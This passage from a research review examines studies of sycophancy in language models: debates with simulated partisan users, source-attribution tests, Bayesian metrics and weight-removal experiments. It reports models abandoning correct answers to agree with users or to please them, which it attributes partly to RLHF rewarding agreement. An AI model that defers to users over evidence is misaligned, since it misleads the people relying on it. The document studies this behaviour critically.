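| Sabiá-4 | 60.5 | 92.1 | 39.5 | 7.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 21.1 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1 | 86.8 | 31.6 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 60.5 | 86.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 47.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.6 | 65.8 | 47.4 | 28.9 |
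| Grok 4.2 | 44.7 | 63.2 | 44.7 | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 36.8 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6 | 23.7 | 55.3 | 60.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 50.0 | 60.5 |

The median rate at which models followed the user's side was 50.0 per cent under direct questions and 78.9 per cent in debate. The rate also varied by topic. Nearly every large assistant followed the user on euthanasia, online betting and veganism even under direct questions, but all of them held that the earth is round.

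Chance can't explain most of this. An assistant that agreed or disagreed at random would be contrarian on as many topics as it was side-following, but in debate every assistant except Claude Haiku 4.5 had few or no contrarian topics. Haiku was contrarian on eight topics and followed the user on three, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The class of any single topic is less reliable. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, only 79.1 per cent of the verdicts matched. Classing a topic as side-following depends on two verdicts. If errors are independent and equally likely for every verdict, at least one of the two would change in a second run about 37 per cent of the time.

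Llama 4 Maverick followed the user on 36 of the 38 topics in debate, compared with nine for Kimi K2 and three for Haiku. Nogueira's group concludes that following the user results from training and that developers can reduce it. The differences between models show that following the user isn't inevitable, but the study didn't vary any model's training to test whether training is the cause.

A low rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model responds less to arguments. Two assistants could respond equally, with a case for a claim tripling the odds they give it and a case against dividing those odds by three. If the first starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.6, it ends at 0.82 after the case for and 0.33 after the case against. If the second starts at 0.9, it ends at 0.96 or 0.75. The study would class the first as a sycophant and the second as holding a position, although they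 differ only in how strongly they lean at the start. Haiku and Kimi may defer less than Llama, or they may have firmer leans on these topics.

### Asking and debating

In Nogueira and colleagues' results, the median rate of side-following was about 1.6 times as high in debate as under direct questions, although they describe it as two to three times as high. Only Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro at least doubled their rates, and neither fits the paper's account, in which models hold positions until someone argues with them. Llama's rate rose by 60.5 percentage points, but only 18.5 of those came from topics on which it had held a position under direct questions. The rest came from topics on which it had refused or shown no clear pattern. Llama refused in 29.8 per cent of its direct conversations and hardly ever in debate, and a topic can't be classed as side-following if the model refuses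 either partisan user. The account fits Sabiá-4 much better, because all of its increase came from topics on which it held a position under direct questions but not in debate.

The increase is also hard to attribute to the arguments because of how the two modes differ. Partisan users gave arguments in both, but the judge looked for a stated opinion in one and for concessions in the other. In a published debate about abortion, Claude Opus 4.6 ends by telling the user "You've built a substantially strong argument," which someone can say while remaining opposed. In Siahkamari and colleagues' climate debates, models accepted their partner's arguments about nine times out of ten, but their ratings often didn't change. Some of the extra agreement with the user's side in debate may therefore be politeness about arguments. A direct question at the end of each debate would have helped to check this.

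Nogueira's group also had the judge assess every reply in a sample of 300 conversations. Under direct questions, the share of replies that matched a partisan user's side rose from 22 per cent on the first turn to 71 per cent on the last. In debate it rose from 41 to 78 per cent. The two modes look almost alike at the end because this measure counts each conversation separately. An assistant that never changed its position would still match half of the partisan users, one on each topic. We have to pair the two conversations on each topic to tell an assistant that already agreed with the user from one that followed the user.

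### Stronger and weaker persuaders

If assistants respond to arguments, better arguers should move them more. Nogueira and colleagues tested this with three persuaders of different capability, all in debate mode. The first test used the 55 combinations of assistant and topic in which the assistant had stayed neutral with the undecided user. Each persuader argued both sides, for a total of 110 conversations per persuader. The second test used 200 of the 438 combinations in which the assistant had taken a side with the undecided user. Each persuader argued the opposite side. The table gives the share of conversations that ended on the persuader's side.

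| Persuader | Neutral targets (%) | Targets with a position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 59.3 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77.3 | 58.6 |

The strongest persuader beat the weakest by 6.3 percentage points with neutral targets and by 12.4 with targets that had a position. The researchers infer that the quality of an argument matters mainly when it has to change an existing view. Results varied widely between targets. Opus moved Mistral Large 3 off its position 94 per cent of the time, and Haiku did so 61 per cent of the time. As targets, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all three persuaders.

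Opus's advantage over Sabiazinho-4 against targets with a position is probably real, since it is more than twice its standard error. There is much less evidence that the advantage shrinks with neutral targets. The two gaps differ by about 6 points, and if we treat the conversations as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 7. (The persuaders faced the same targets, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller.)

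The inference also depends on counting successes rather than failures. Any persuader usually succeeded with neutral targets, so Opus had little room to do better. Replacing Sabiazinho-4 with Opus reduced failures by 28 per cent with neutral targets and by 30 per cent with the others, so by that measure the persuader mattered about equally in both tests.

The study didn't measure the quality of the arguments either, but inferred it from the capability of the model that wrote them. Haiku and Sabiazinho-4 did about equally well against targets with a position, so the result depends on how Opus differs from those two. Opus may have made better arguments, but it may also have been more persistent or more willing to defend claims it would normally reject. GPT-6 Luna drifted away from its assigned side in the climate debates, and a persuader that did the same here would persuade fewer targets, however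 good its arguments were.

Each target's baseline came from a single conversation, but about a fifth of verdicts change in a second run. Only 11 per cent of the baselines were neutral, so many of the 55 neutral targets may usually take a side and just didn't in that conversation. Some of the other targets would have changed sides in a second conversation with the undecided user, and the test counts those changes as the persuader's effect. These errors make the two groups of targets more alike, so they would tend to hide a real difference between the gaps rather than create a false one.

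Even a repeatable baseline might not reflect much commitment. In the conversations the judge assessed turn by turn, assistants debating an undecided user took a side in only 8 per cent of first replies, and mostly did so only on the fifth turn, after the user had pressed them. Each persuader then began a new conversation, in which the target hadn't stated the position the persuader was meant to change. Models seem much firmer once they have stated a position. In the debate setting of *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B kept to its initial argument for an average of 4.90 turns when the user disagreed, and reversed its stance only 0.02 times per conversation. OpenAI's o3-mini was firmer still. These are different models on a different test, so the comparison is only suggestive.

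### Weakening one side of a debate

An experimenter can also vary the quality of the arguments by telling a persuader to argue badly. Rennard and colleagues did this in some of their four-turn debates between two copies of a model, which a third copy read. In "fair" debates, both speakers argued normally. In "biased" debates, the speaker defending the side that the reader had first favoured was told to act as a poor debater, and it produced vague or illogical arguments with some "um" and "uh". The reader saw both sides in every debate, so it couldn't simply adopt the only side presented.

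GPT-4's average shift on the scale from −10 to +10 rose from 2.49 points after fair debates to 3.39 after biased ones, in which the favoured side was weakened. Mistral Large's rose from 1.85 to 4.79. The shift barely changed for Llama 3.1 70B (3.45 and 3.60) or the smallest Llama (8.82 and 8.91). Rennard's group take a small shift after a biased debate as a sign of a strong lean. By that standard, Qwen2 72B had the strongest lean, with a shift of 0.05 points.

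These averages give the size of the shifts but not their direction, so the effect of quality is hard to judge. A fair debate can push a reader further towards the side it already leans towards, as in one published example where a reader's support for adoption by same-sex couples rose from 8 to 10. A biased debate should push the reader the other way. Weakening one side changed GPT-4's final opinion by nearly 6 points if the fair and biased debates always shifted it in opposite directions, but by less than 1 if they always shifted it in the same direction.

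The researchers also always weakened the side that the reader favoured and never tested the reverse. According to the published prompts, the speaker who disagreed with the statement always opened the debate, and the speaker who agreed always closed it. A reader that gave extra weight to the last speaker, or that tended to agree with any statement, would have moved towards agreement after both fair and biased debates. This could explain the result for the smallest Llama, whose shift barely depended on how well its side had argued. The final question also reminded the reader of its first answer, which may have made other models shift less.

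For comparison, 20 people rated 16 of the statements before and after reading fair debates. None changed their rating on abortion, but they were more easily persuaded on nonsense questions, such as whether drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles. Rennard and colleagues conclude that people's opinions are more deeply rooted than the models' on most topics. This result is tentative because the study used only 20 readers and two statements per topic.

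### Deference or ordinary updating

A single argument for each side is enough to test whether a model follows the side argued to it. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) had GPT-4 write one argument for and one against each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test. Four older models rated each statement from −2 to +2 with no argument, with the supporting argument and with the opposing one, ten times each. The table gives the average ratings when the argument was in the same prompt as the question.

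| Model | No argument | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command R | −0.38 | +0.39 | −1.04 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | +0.79 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.39 | +0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | +0.57 | +0.07 |

All four models agreed more with a statement after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. But DeepSeek-R1's average agreement didn't rise after supporting arguments, and Llama 3.2 agreed more after opposing arguments than after reading nothing. Llama's agreement rose by 0.88 points after supporting arguments, but the difference between supporting and opposing arguments was only 0.50 points, so something other than the side argued also raised its agreement. Testing only supporting arguments would have overstated how much they persuaded Llama.

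Llama did move in the expected direction, on average, when the opposing argument came in a second turn, after its first answer. Kaur reports that ratings in that condition shifted by an average of 1.44 points, ignoring direction, but the average rating fell by only 0.33. If both figures cover the same answers, roughly two fifths of the movement was towards the claim being argued against. Ratings of some statements, such as "No one can feel naturally homosexual", hardly changed in any model, while ratings of others, such as whether charity is better than social security, changed easily.

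Kaur calls this sycophancy and says that the models mirror the user's stance. But the prompt presented the text only as an argument for or against the claim, with no suggestion that the user believed it. The models were also asked for the "correct opinion", which is a good reason to use any relevant material in the prompt.

The same doubt applies to the debates with simulated users, since a rational listener who hears only one side should move towards it. Both imaginary assistants above follow Bayes' rule exactly, yet one of them still counts as a sycophant. *BASIL* (2025) therefore proposes a Bayesian measure that controls for the rational response to evidence before counting a shift as sycophancy.

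How far a model should rationally move depends on how surprising the argument is. A persuader told to argue one side will find arguments whether or not the claim is true, so a careful listener should discount them. The arguments about abortion or the death penalty also appear many times in a model's training text, so hearing them again is hardly new evidence. A complete reversal on a familiar topic therefore probably goes further than the evidence warrants, although the four-way verdicts don't distinguish a complete reversal from a move just past the midpoint. Some assistants also followed the user in debates about vaccines, climate change and evolution. These are the clearest candidates for deference, because five messages from a stranger shouldn't outweigh the scientific evidence.

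Taking the reasons out of the messages gives a cleaner test. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added short phrases such as "It is probably not the case" to 500 contested yes-or-no questions and compared the answers with those after the opposite phrase. Their score is

S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" when nudged towards yes / share of "yes" when nudged towards no).

A score of 0 means the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means "yes" was ten times as common when the user favoured it. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.66 and 0.64, so they answered yes about four and a half times as often when the user favoured it. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06, and −0.35 when the user sounded most certain. It was the only one of the six models to move against the user overall, which gives some support to the tendency to disagree that it showed in the Portuguese debates.

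These models followed a stance with no reasons behind it, so at least some side-following doesn't need an argument. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the score is based on a ratio and so depends on the model's starting lean. Going from 1 to 10 per cent "yes" gives a score of 1, but going from 50 to 100 per cent gives only 0.3. The most consistent trigger was a nudge phrased as a command, which a model may follow without changing its opinion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) questions whether the user matters much, since models often adopt the same claim when the prompt attributes it to someone else.

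## Does the model weigh the claim or defer to the speaker?

A model that adopts a user's unsupported claim may be favoring an answer that pleases the user, or it may be treating the claim as information about the question. Experimenters can investigate this by keeping the claim the same and changing who makes it, how reliable the speaker sounds, or who will see the answer.

### Two explanations of sycophancy

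The older explanation is that models learn to seek approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined preference data from the AI company Anthropic. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts their findings that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering.

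Even a slight preference among raters for agreement can make a model agree much more often. In its standard form, RLHF multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(r/β), where r is the extra reward for agreeing and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. If a model agreed with a false claim 30 per cent of the time before this training, r = 0.1 and β = 0.05 would multiply its odds of agreeing by about 7.4, and it would then agree 76 per cent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an account of this amplification and notes that the earlier evidence was mostly observational and didn't cleanly separate causes.

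Itai Shapira, who also co-wrote that paper, proposes another explanation with Myra Cheng and Hadas Orgad in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026). Models constantly revise their answers to fit information in the prompt, which is usually what we want. On this view, a sycophantic model gives a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves, and it might do the same with a claim from anyone else.

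Both explanations could be true, since rewarding agreement may be how models learned to overweight what they read. But they predict different behaviour. A model that seeks approval should agree with a claim more when it comes from the user than when it comes from someone else, agree more when the user will see the answer, and respond to what the user wants as well as what the user believes. A model that overweights what it reads should follow claims from anyone, follow reliable speakers more, and ignore wishes, because wanting a claim to be true is not evidence for it.

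### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira's group tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two from the GPT-5.6 family (Luna and Terra) on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. They kept questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the option plausible, they chose the wrong answer that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated most likely.

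The sentence attributed the answer to the user, to a neutral third party such as a friend, to a professor, to a textbook, or to several independent experts. In another version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer. All of these influenced the models. The apparently credible sources did so much more often than the user, but the user was more influential than the friend. This could be because models try to please the user, though a model might also assume that the user knows more about the question than an unnamed friend.

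The models also followed a source's wrong answer more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate (correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time). They were particularly likely to follow the lookup tool, but a user who only reported the tool's result moved most of them nearly as much. So models respond to how good the evidence sounds, but perhaps not to whether there is reason to trust the person reporting it.

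In the most direct comparison, the user and a source disagreed. One prompt included the sentences "A university professor says the answer is C" and "I believe the answer is D", with both answers wrong. The researchers also swapped the two answers so that neither speaker always had the more tempting one. When the models changed their answers, they usually switched to the one given by the more trustworthy source, often by a large margin. If their main tendency were to please the user, they should have usually switched to the user's answer instead.

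### How far a model should move

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much weight a claim deserves. Let b be the model's belief in answer B before anyone endorses it, p the chance that the source names B if B is right, and q the chance that it names B if B is wrong. After the source names B,

warranted belief in B = p × b / [p × b + q × (1 − b)].

Suppose a model faces ten options. It gives A, the correct answer, a probability of 0.8 and gives B 0.1. A source with 90 per cent accuracy then names B. If its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options, q is 0.1/9, or about 0.011, and

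warranted belief in B = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9.

If the source is right 50 per cent of the time, the model should switch to B, even though B is wrong, because its belief in B should rise to 0.5, slightly above the 0.44 for A. The model should keep its answer if the source is right only 20 per cent of the time, since its belief in B then reaches only 0.2.

The result depends heavily on how confident the model was at the start. If it had given A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.005, even the 90 per cent source would raise B only to about 0.29. The result also depends on which wrong answers the source tends to give. If a 90 per cent source always says B when it is wrong, q is 0.1, and the first model's belief in B should rise to 0.5 instead of 0.9. This matters here because the experimenters chose the most tempting wrong answer.

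So the share of wrong answers a model adopts doesn't by itself show that it overreacted. Shapira and colleagues accept this, and they judge a change by the support available at the time without trying to say exactly how far a model should move. The argument that a change is excessive is strongest when a user says only "I believe the answer is C", which gives a capable model very little evidence about an exam question it can already answer.

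### Less deferential, or more stubborn?

A model that rarely gives way to users may be good at judging evidence, or it may rarely change its answer for anyone. To tell which, the researchers added questions that each model had got wrong and suggested the right answer. On these questions, which made up half of the set, changing to the suggested answer was an improvement.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus is much less sycophantic by the usual measure. But when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet.

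Neither pattern is ideal. Half of the suggestions from credible sources were correct, so Opus accepted at most 54 per cent of the correct ones, and Sonnet accepted at least 96 per cent of the incorrect ones. Sonnet's acceptance rate differed more between users and credible sources, by 20 percentage points compared with six for Opus, but Sonnet hardly ever rejected a credible source. Opus may also just have been more confident in its first answers.

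Instructions not to be sycophantic had a similar side effect. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to follow credible sources. The reductions in sycophancy and in following credible sources correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open models, where the researchers also tried altering internal activity directly. These comparisons were within each model, so differences in confidence between models can't explain the correlations.

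Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure deference to users on a continuous scale. They tested 18 models on 349 claims, using prompts in which the user sounded more or less convinced but offered no new evidence. Other models estimated the degree of belief that each prompt and each answer expressed. For every claim, the researchers then fitted

log odds of the model's belief = α + β × log odds of the user's belief,

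where the log odds of a probability x are ln[x / (1 − x)]. The score is the average β multiplied by 100.

In the August 2026 results for ordinary conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored +1, GPT-5.6 Sol +7, Grok 4.6 +14, Gemini 3.7 Flash +16 and GLM-5.2 +28. If a user's apparent belief rises from 50 to 90 per cent, a model that starts at 50 per cent would rise to about 65 per cent with a score of 28, and to about 54 per cent with a score of 7.

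All 18 models deferred more when the user gave them a task that assumed the claim was true. On these tasks, the leading models scored between +17 and +70, although Botas and colleagues included only tasks where the truth of the claim seemed to matter. When asked to write a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign but corrected the number. A model that challenges a claim in conversation may therefore accept the same claim when a task assumes it. Many dialogue experiments give models such tasks, including defending an assigned opinion.

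The order of the models is more reliable than the exact scores. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash. Botas and colleagues also warn that an unreasonably rigid model could score well, as the comparison between Opus and Sonnet suggests. The score also doesn't compare the user with other speakers, so it can't show whether a model changes its opinion to please the user.

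### Separating the user from the evidence

*BASIL* (2025) combines a source control with Bayes' rule, and works even when a question has no right answer. It covers judgements about how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether an action is acceptable in a particular country. The models state probabilities when the prompt contains no outside opinion, a named third party's opinion, or the user's opinion.

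The descriptive metric is the change in log odds between these conditions. Suppose a model gives an action an 80 per cent chance of being acceptable, and this rises to 85 per cent if "James believes" it is acceptable and to 90 per cent if "I believe" it is. Adding James's opinion raises the log odds by 0.35. Replacing James with the user raises them by a further 0.46, which is the extra influence of the user.

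The normative metric measures how far the model is from its own Bayesian answer. Before hearing any opinion, the model states how likely it thinks the action is to be acceptable, and how likely some piece of evidence would be if the action were acceptable and if it weren't. If these are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, then

warranted belief = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75.

The model in the example was already 5 percentage points too high with no opinion in the prompt, and the user's opinion increased its error to 15. If it had started at 65 per cent, the same deference would have raised it to 75 and removed the error. A model can therefore become more Bayesian by deferring to the user rather than weighing the claim.

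The table gives descriptive results for when models stated one probability directly. The last column shows how the user's extra influence would change a belief of 50 per cent.

| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Replacing the third party with the user | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | +1.163 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | +0.624 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.264 | +0.351 | 59% |
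| Phi-4 14B | +0.183 | +0.201 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.323 | +0.075 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.083 | +0.069 | 52% |

The user had significantly more influence than the third party in every model, which *BASIL* calls "definitive proof" of an outsized effect. That description seems fair for the two small Llama models. But the extra influence was tiny in GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and most of GPT-4o-mini's movement also occurred when the opinion came from the third party. The comparison also assumes that the user's opinion is no better evidence than the third party's, though the user may know more about the situation.

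The normative results are harder to interpret. Even without an outside opinion, the models' typical errors ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the warranted belief used as the standard comes from probabilities that are often inconsistent. Adding the user's opinion changed these errors by between −0.03 and +0.06. *BASIL* reports that deference increased the error when the model's belief was already too high, but this is true by definition, because raising a belief that is too high moves it further from the warranted belief. The warranted belief also leaves out any evidence the opinion provides, so the metric would count even a justified response to an expert as an error.

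*BASIL* also describes an attempt to train deference out of Llama 3.2 1B, using the model's own most Bayesian answers. The user's extra influence fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the third party's influence rose from −0.042 to +0.657. The trained model treated the two speakers more alike, largely because it had started following the third party. When measured by repeated sampling instead of a single stated probability, the total effect of the user's opinion rose from 0.505 to 0.774.

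### Changing who sees the answer

In these experiments, the user both makes a claim and reads the answer. Shapira and colleagues separated the two roles by telling the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both versions, they included the user's mistaken belief and told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness.

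The user's belief moved the frontier models towards the wrong option by a similar amount whether or not the user would see the answer. To check that the models hadn't just ignored the instructions, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer. They also tested whether the models could use this information by giving them a second decision, in which one option earned 0.8 points if the user saw the response and nothing otherwise, while the other always earned 0.4.

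The result counts against the idea that models agree to please whoever is reading. But it is weaker evidence against the idea that they learned to agree by seeking approval. Human raters read the answers during RLHF, so the model has little opportunity to learn to stop agreeing when nobody will read its answer. Telling the model that only correctness counts may also remove the motive for pleasing the user in both conditions, which would leave no difference between them.

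Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, found that an audience mattered when the question had no right answer. They told six models that a meeting of 20 people was deciding whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit, stated that several colleagues preferred the other, and described the ballot in a single sentence as either secret or named.

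When four colleagues took the opposite view, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B were more likely to vote with them if the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 barely responded to the named ballot, but conformed much more when the prompt said the vote would count in a performance review. Llama 3.1 8B didn't conform in any condition. The other five models also conformed more when their colleagues had seen the room where the fruit would go, so they responded to information as well as social pressure.

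In Llama 3.1 70B, the named ballot and the better-informed colleagues shifted early processing in different directions. Bito et al. take this as preliminary evidence that the two kinds of conformity have different mechanisms.

A vote can differ from the voter's opinion, however. Someone who prefers apples might vote for a banana to keep colleagues happy, especially when nothing important is at stake. The study ran each prompt 120 times, but five of the six models used a temperature of 0 or 0.1, so their repeated answers were probably much the same and count for far fewer than 120 independent observations. The study still shows that the null result from exam questions may not apply everywhere. The experiments also differ in their models, in whether the pressure came from a user or from colleagues, and in whether the prompt said that only correctness counted, so we can't tell which difference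 led to the different results.

### Removing the weights behind deference

If deference to users is part of a general response to information, removing the weights that support this deference should also weaken the model's response to information from other sources. Shapira's group tested this on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

They collected 512 examples per model in which it had abandoned a correct answer because of the user. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would increase the loss ℓ, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the sycophantic answer:

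change in loss ≈ −w × (slope of ℓ with respect to w).

If w is 0.02 and the slope is −5, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.1, which multiplies the probability of that answer by about 0.90. The researchers averaged this estimate over the examples and excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They then set the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest averages to zero, about one in ten million of the model's weights.

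On new questions with the same wording, this lowered the rate at which Llama gave way to users from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent, and Qwen's from 51.3 to 29.4 per cent. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Most of the models' other abilities changed little, though Qwen's score on MMLU, an earlier test of general knowledge, fell from 67.9 to 64.3 per cent.

The models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was right and the model was wrong. In Llama, the increase in the log odds of the correct answer after a source suggested it fell from 6.14 to 2.86 for reliable sources and from 5.91 to 2.95 for users. In Qwen, it fell from 24.86 to 18.72 for reliable sources and from 19.06 to 13.29 for users. None of the examples used to choose the weights involved a reliable source, so this is good evidence that the models respond to users and reliable sources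 through a shared mechanism.

The models use only partly the same mechanism to defer to users and to respond to reliable sources. The researchers first chose 1,000 weights using examples of deference to users. When they chose 1,000 again using examples with reliable sources and no user opinion, 38.8 per cent in Llama and 30.2 per cent in Qwen matched the original selection. When they used new examples of deference to users instead, 84.7 per cent matched in Llama and 69.9 per cent in Qwen. Weights chosen for factual recall overlapped by 1 per cent or less.

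In Llama, the shared weights may also do something simpler than weigh evidence, such as copy an option endorsed in the prompt. Removing them roughly halved the effect of a source that named the correct answer, but reduced the effect of a source that doubted a correct answer only from 4.24 to 3.68. In Qwen, the effect of such doubts fell by about 40 per cent, so copying is a less convincing explanation there. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) similarly reports that a small set of early attention heads, which carry information between words, transmits the user's opinion when the user states a preferred answer, but that the mechanism can differ for other forms of influence.

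### Wishes, beliefs and claimed reasons

Shapira and colleagues tried other kinds of pressure to check that removing the weights worked beyond the original examples. Some users said only what they wanted, as in "I'd be pleased if you said B". Others stated a belief or doubt. A third group claimed to have a reason, such as that eliminating the alternatives supported B, without explaining how. The table shows the share of answers that the unaltered models changed, with and without an instruction to avoid being overly agreeable and check the user's claims.

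| What the user offers | Llama (%) | Llama, instructed (%) | Qwen (%) | Qwen, instructed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wish | 57.7 | 4.3 | 73.6 | 41.8 |
| A belief or doubt | 57.4 | 21.8 | 51.3 | 48.3 |
| A claimed reason | 89.7 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 70.1 |

A user's wish provides no evidence about a science question, yet Llama gave way to wishes as often as to beliefs, and Qwen gave way to wishes more often than to beliefs. This is hard to explain by saying that the models gave too much weight to the user's information. They may have favored answers that please the user, or treated the wish as an instruction about what to answer.

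The instruction almost stopped Llama from giving in to users' wishes but had little effect on how it responded when users claimed to have a reason. Qwen showed the same contrast, less strongly. This suggests that these models have at least two tendencies, one to accommodate users, which an instruction can suppress, and another to accept anything that sounds like support. The comparison is rough because the prompts also differed in format, with the claimed reasons coming after the model had already answered. But pushback at that stage without a reason changed only 38.1 per cent of Qwen's answers, compared with 72.1 per cent when the user claimed to have one. The frontier models weren't tested with these wishes, so the result may not apply to them.

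### Questions without a right answer

Most of this evidence concerns questions of fact, where a professor or textbook is clearly worth listening to. It is less clear how much weight a professor's view of abortion deserves, and nobody can measure how accurate a source is on whether a carbon tax is fair. When users want advice, their values may also be relevant.

The weights that Shapira's group removed had much less influence on judgements of this kind. When a user challenged the model's verdict on who was to blame in a personal conflict, the original Llama reversed it 33 per cent of the time and the altered version 28 per cent. For Qwen, the figures were 54 and 52 per cent. The models' tendency to adopt a user's framing of a subjective situation stayed at 91 per cent in Llama and rose from 95 to 98 per cent in Qwen. The researchers conclude that sycophancy may not be a single fault, so a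 finding about deference on exam questions may not extend to political or moral opinions.

Uncertainty might affect deference as much as subject matter does. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) examined cases in which a model's private evidence and the evidence from other people's choices cancelled out. Bayes' rule gives each answer a probability of 0.5 in these cases, so a model that consistently follows the others is giving them too much weight. In a medical task, the models more often chose the answer that their private evidence supported. In a legal task with greater uncertainty, they followed the others significantly more. A contested opinion on which a model has only a weak lean may resemble the legal task, so the model would be more likely to defer there than on the exam questions.

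## Do stronger arguments move models more than weaker ones?

A model that shifts toward an opinion just because someone states it may still respond to reasons. If it does, a strong argument should move it further than a weak argument for the same position.

### Two messages that differ only in quality

Suppose a persuader can support a carbon tax with either of these sentences:

- A carbon tax makes polluting dearer, so the firms that can cut emissions most cheaply will cut them first.
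- A carbon tax is a tax on carbon, and every living thing needs carbon, so the tax will help nature.

Both take the same side, in the same confident tone and at about the same length. The second is a bad argument, because nothing about the tax follows from the fact that living things need carbon. If Y is again the target's average opinion after a message, then

effect of quality = Y(strong argument) − Y(weak argument).

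Deference to the speaker and a lean towards the tax should each raise both terms by about the same amount, so neither should affect the difference. This requires messages that differ only in the strength of their arguments. An argument that cites a professor adds a source as well as a reason. Replacing a weak persuader with a more capable one, as Nogueira's group did, changes the reasons, the wording and the persistence at once.

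Tone can affect how well an appeal persuades a model. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, out of correct yes-or-no answers about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech. They tested each set of appeals in its original wording, in a politer version and with added statistics. On average across all models and subjects, the models kept their correct answers on 33 per cent of questions when they received the original appeals, 41 per cent with the polite versions and 38 per cent with the versions that included statistics.

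Appeals rewritten to include statistics were less persuasive than the originals, but those rewritten only to be polite lost at least as much force. The statistics may therefore not be the cause, since GPT-4o did the rewriting and may have made the appeals less forceful whatever it added. The effect also varied by model and subject. Polite wording raised Mistral 7B's resistance on hate speech from 45.5 to 74.1 per cent, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's resistance on medicine from 42.9 to 32.4 per cent.

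### What counts as a stronger argument

In 2023, Breum and colleagues made an early attempt to compare kinds of argument. They had Llama 2 write arguments about climate change that emphasised different things, such as facts, trust or the speaker's status. A simulated sceptic and human raters broadly agreed on which kinds were most convincing, though people markedly preferred facts. The study was promising, but it covered only one topic, on which the evidence and the model's lean favour the same side.

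Human ratings are the most obvious measure of an argument's strength, but raters often disagree. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case, and the graduates picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

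Logical validity is a stricter standard. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Few political arguments are valid, because even good evidence usually only makes a conclusion more likely. Factual accuracy is easier to check, but it doesn't measure the reasoning, since even the bad carbon-tax argument has true premises.

Researchers can also use arguments that did or didn't change a real person's mind. This measures persuasion directly, but people respond to charm and prejudice as well as evidence. When a model's choice of the more convincing argument differs from people's, the model may be assessing the arguments poorly, or it may be correctly ignoring charm or prejudice.

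### Giving an advocate better material

Suttle and Lillis tested whether better content wins more legal cases. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote five arguments for each side of each case, under two conditions. In one, the advocate saw the facts and the central legal question. In the other, it also saw a summary of the arguments both sides made in the real case. The judges were also models, including three of the four advocates. They read the facts and one argument for each side, then named a winner.

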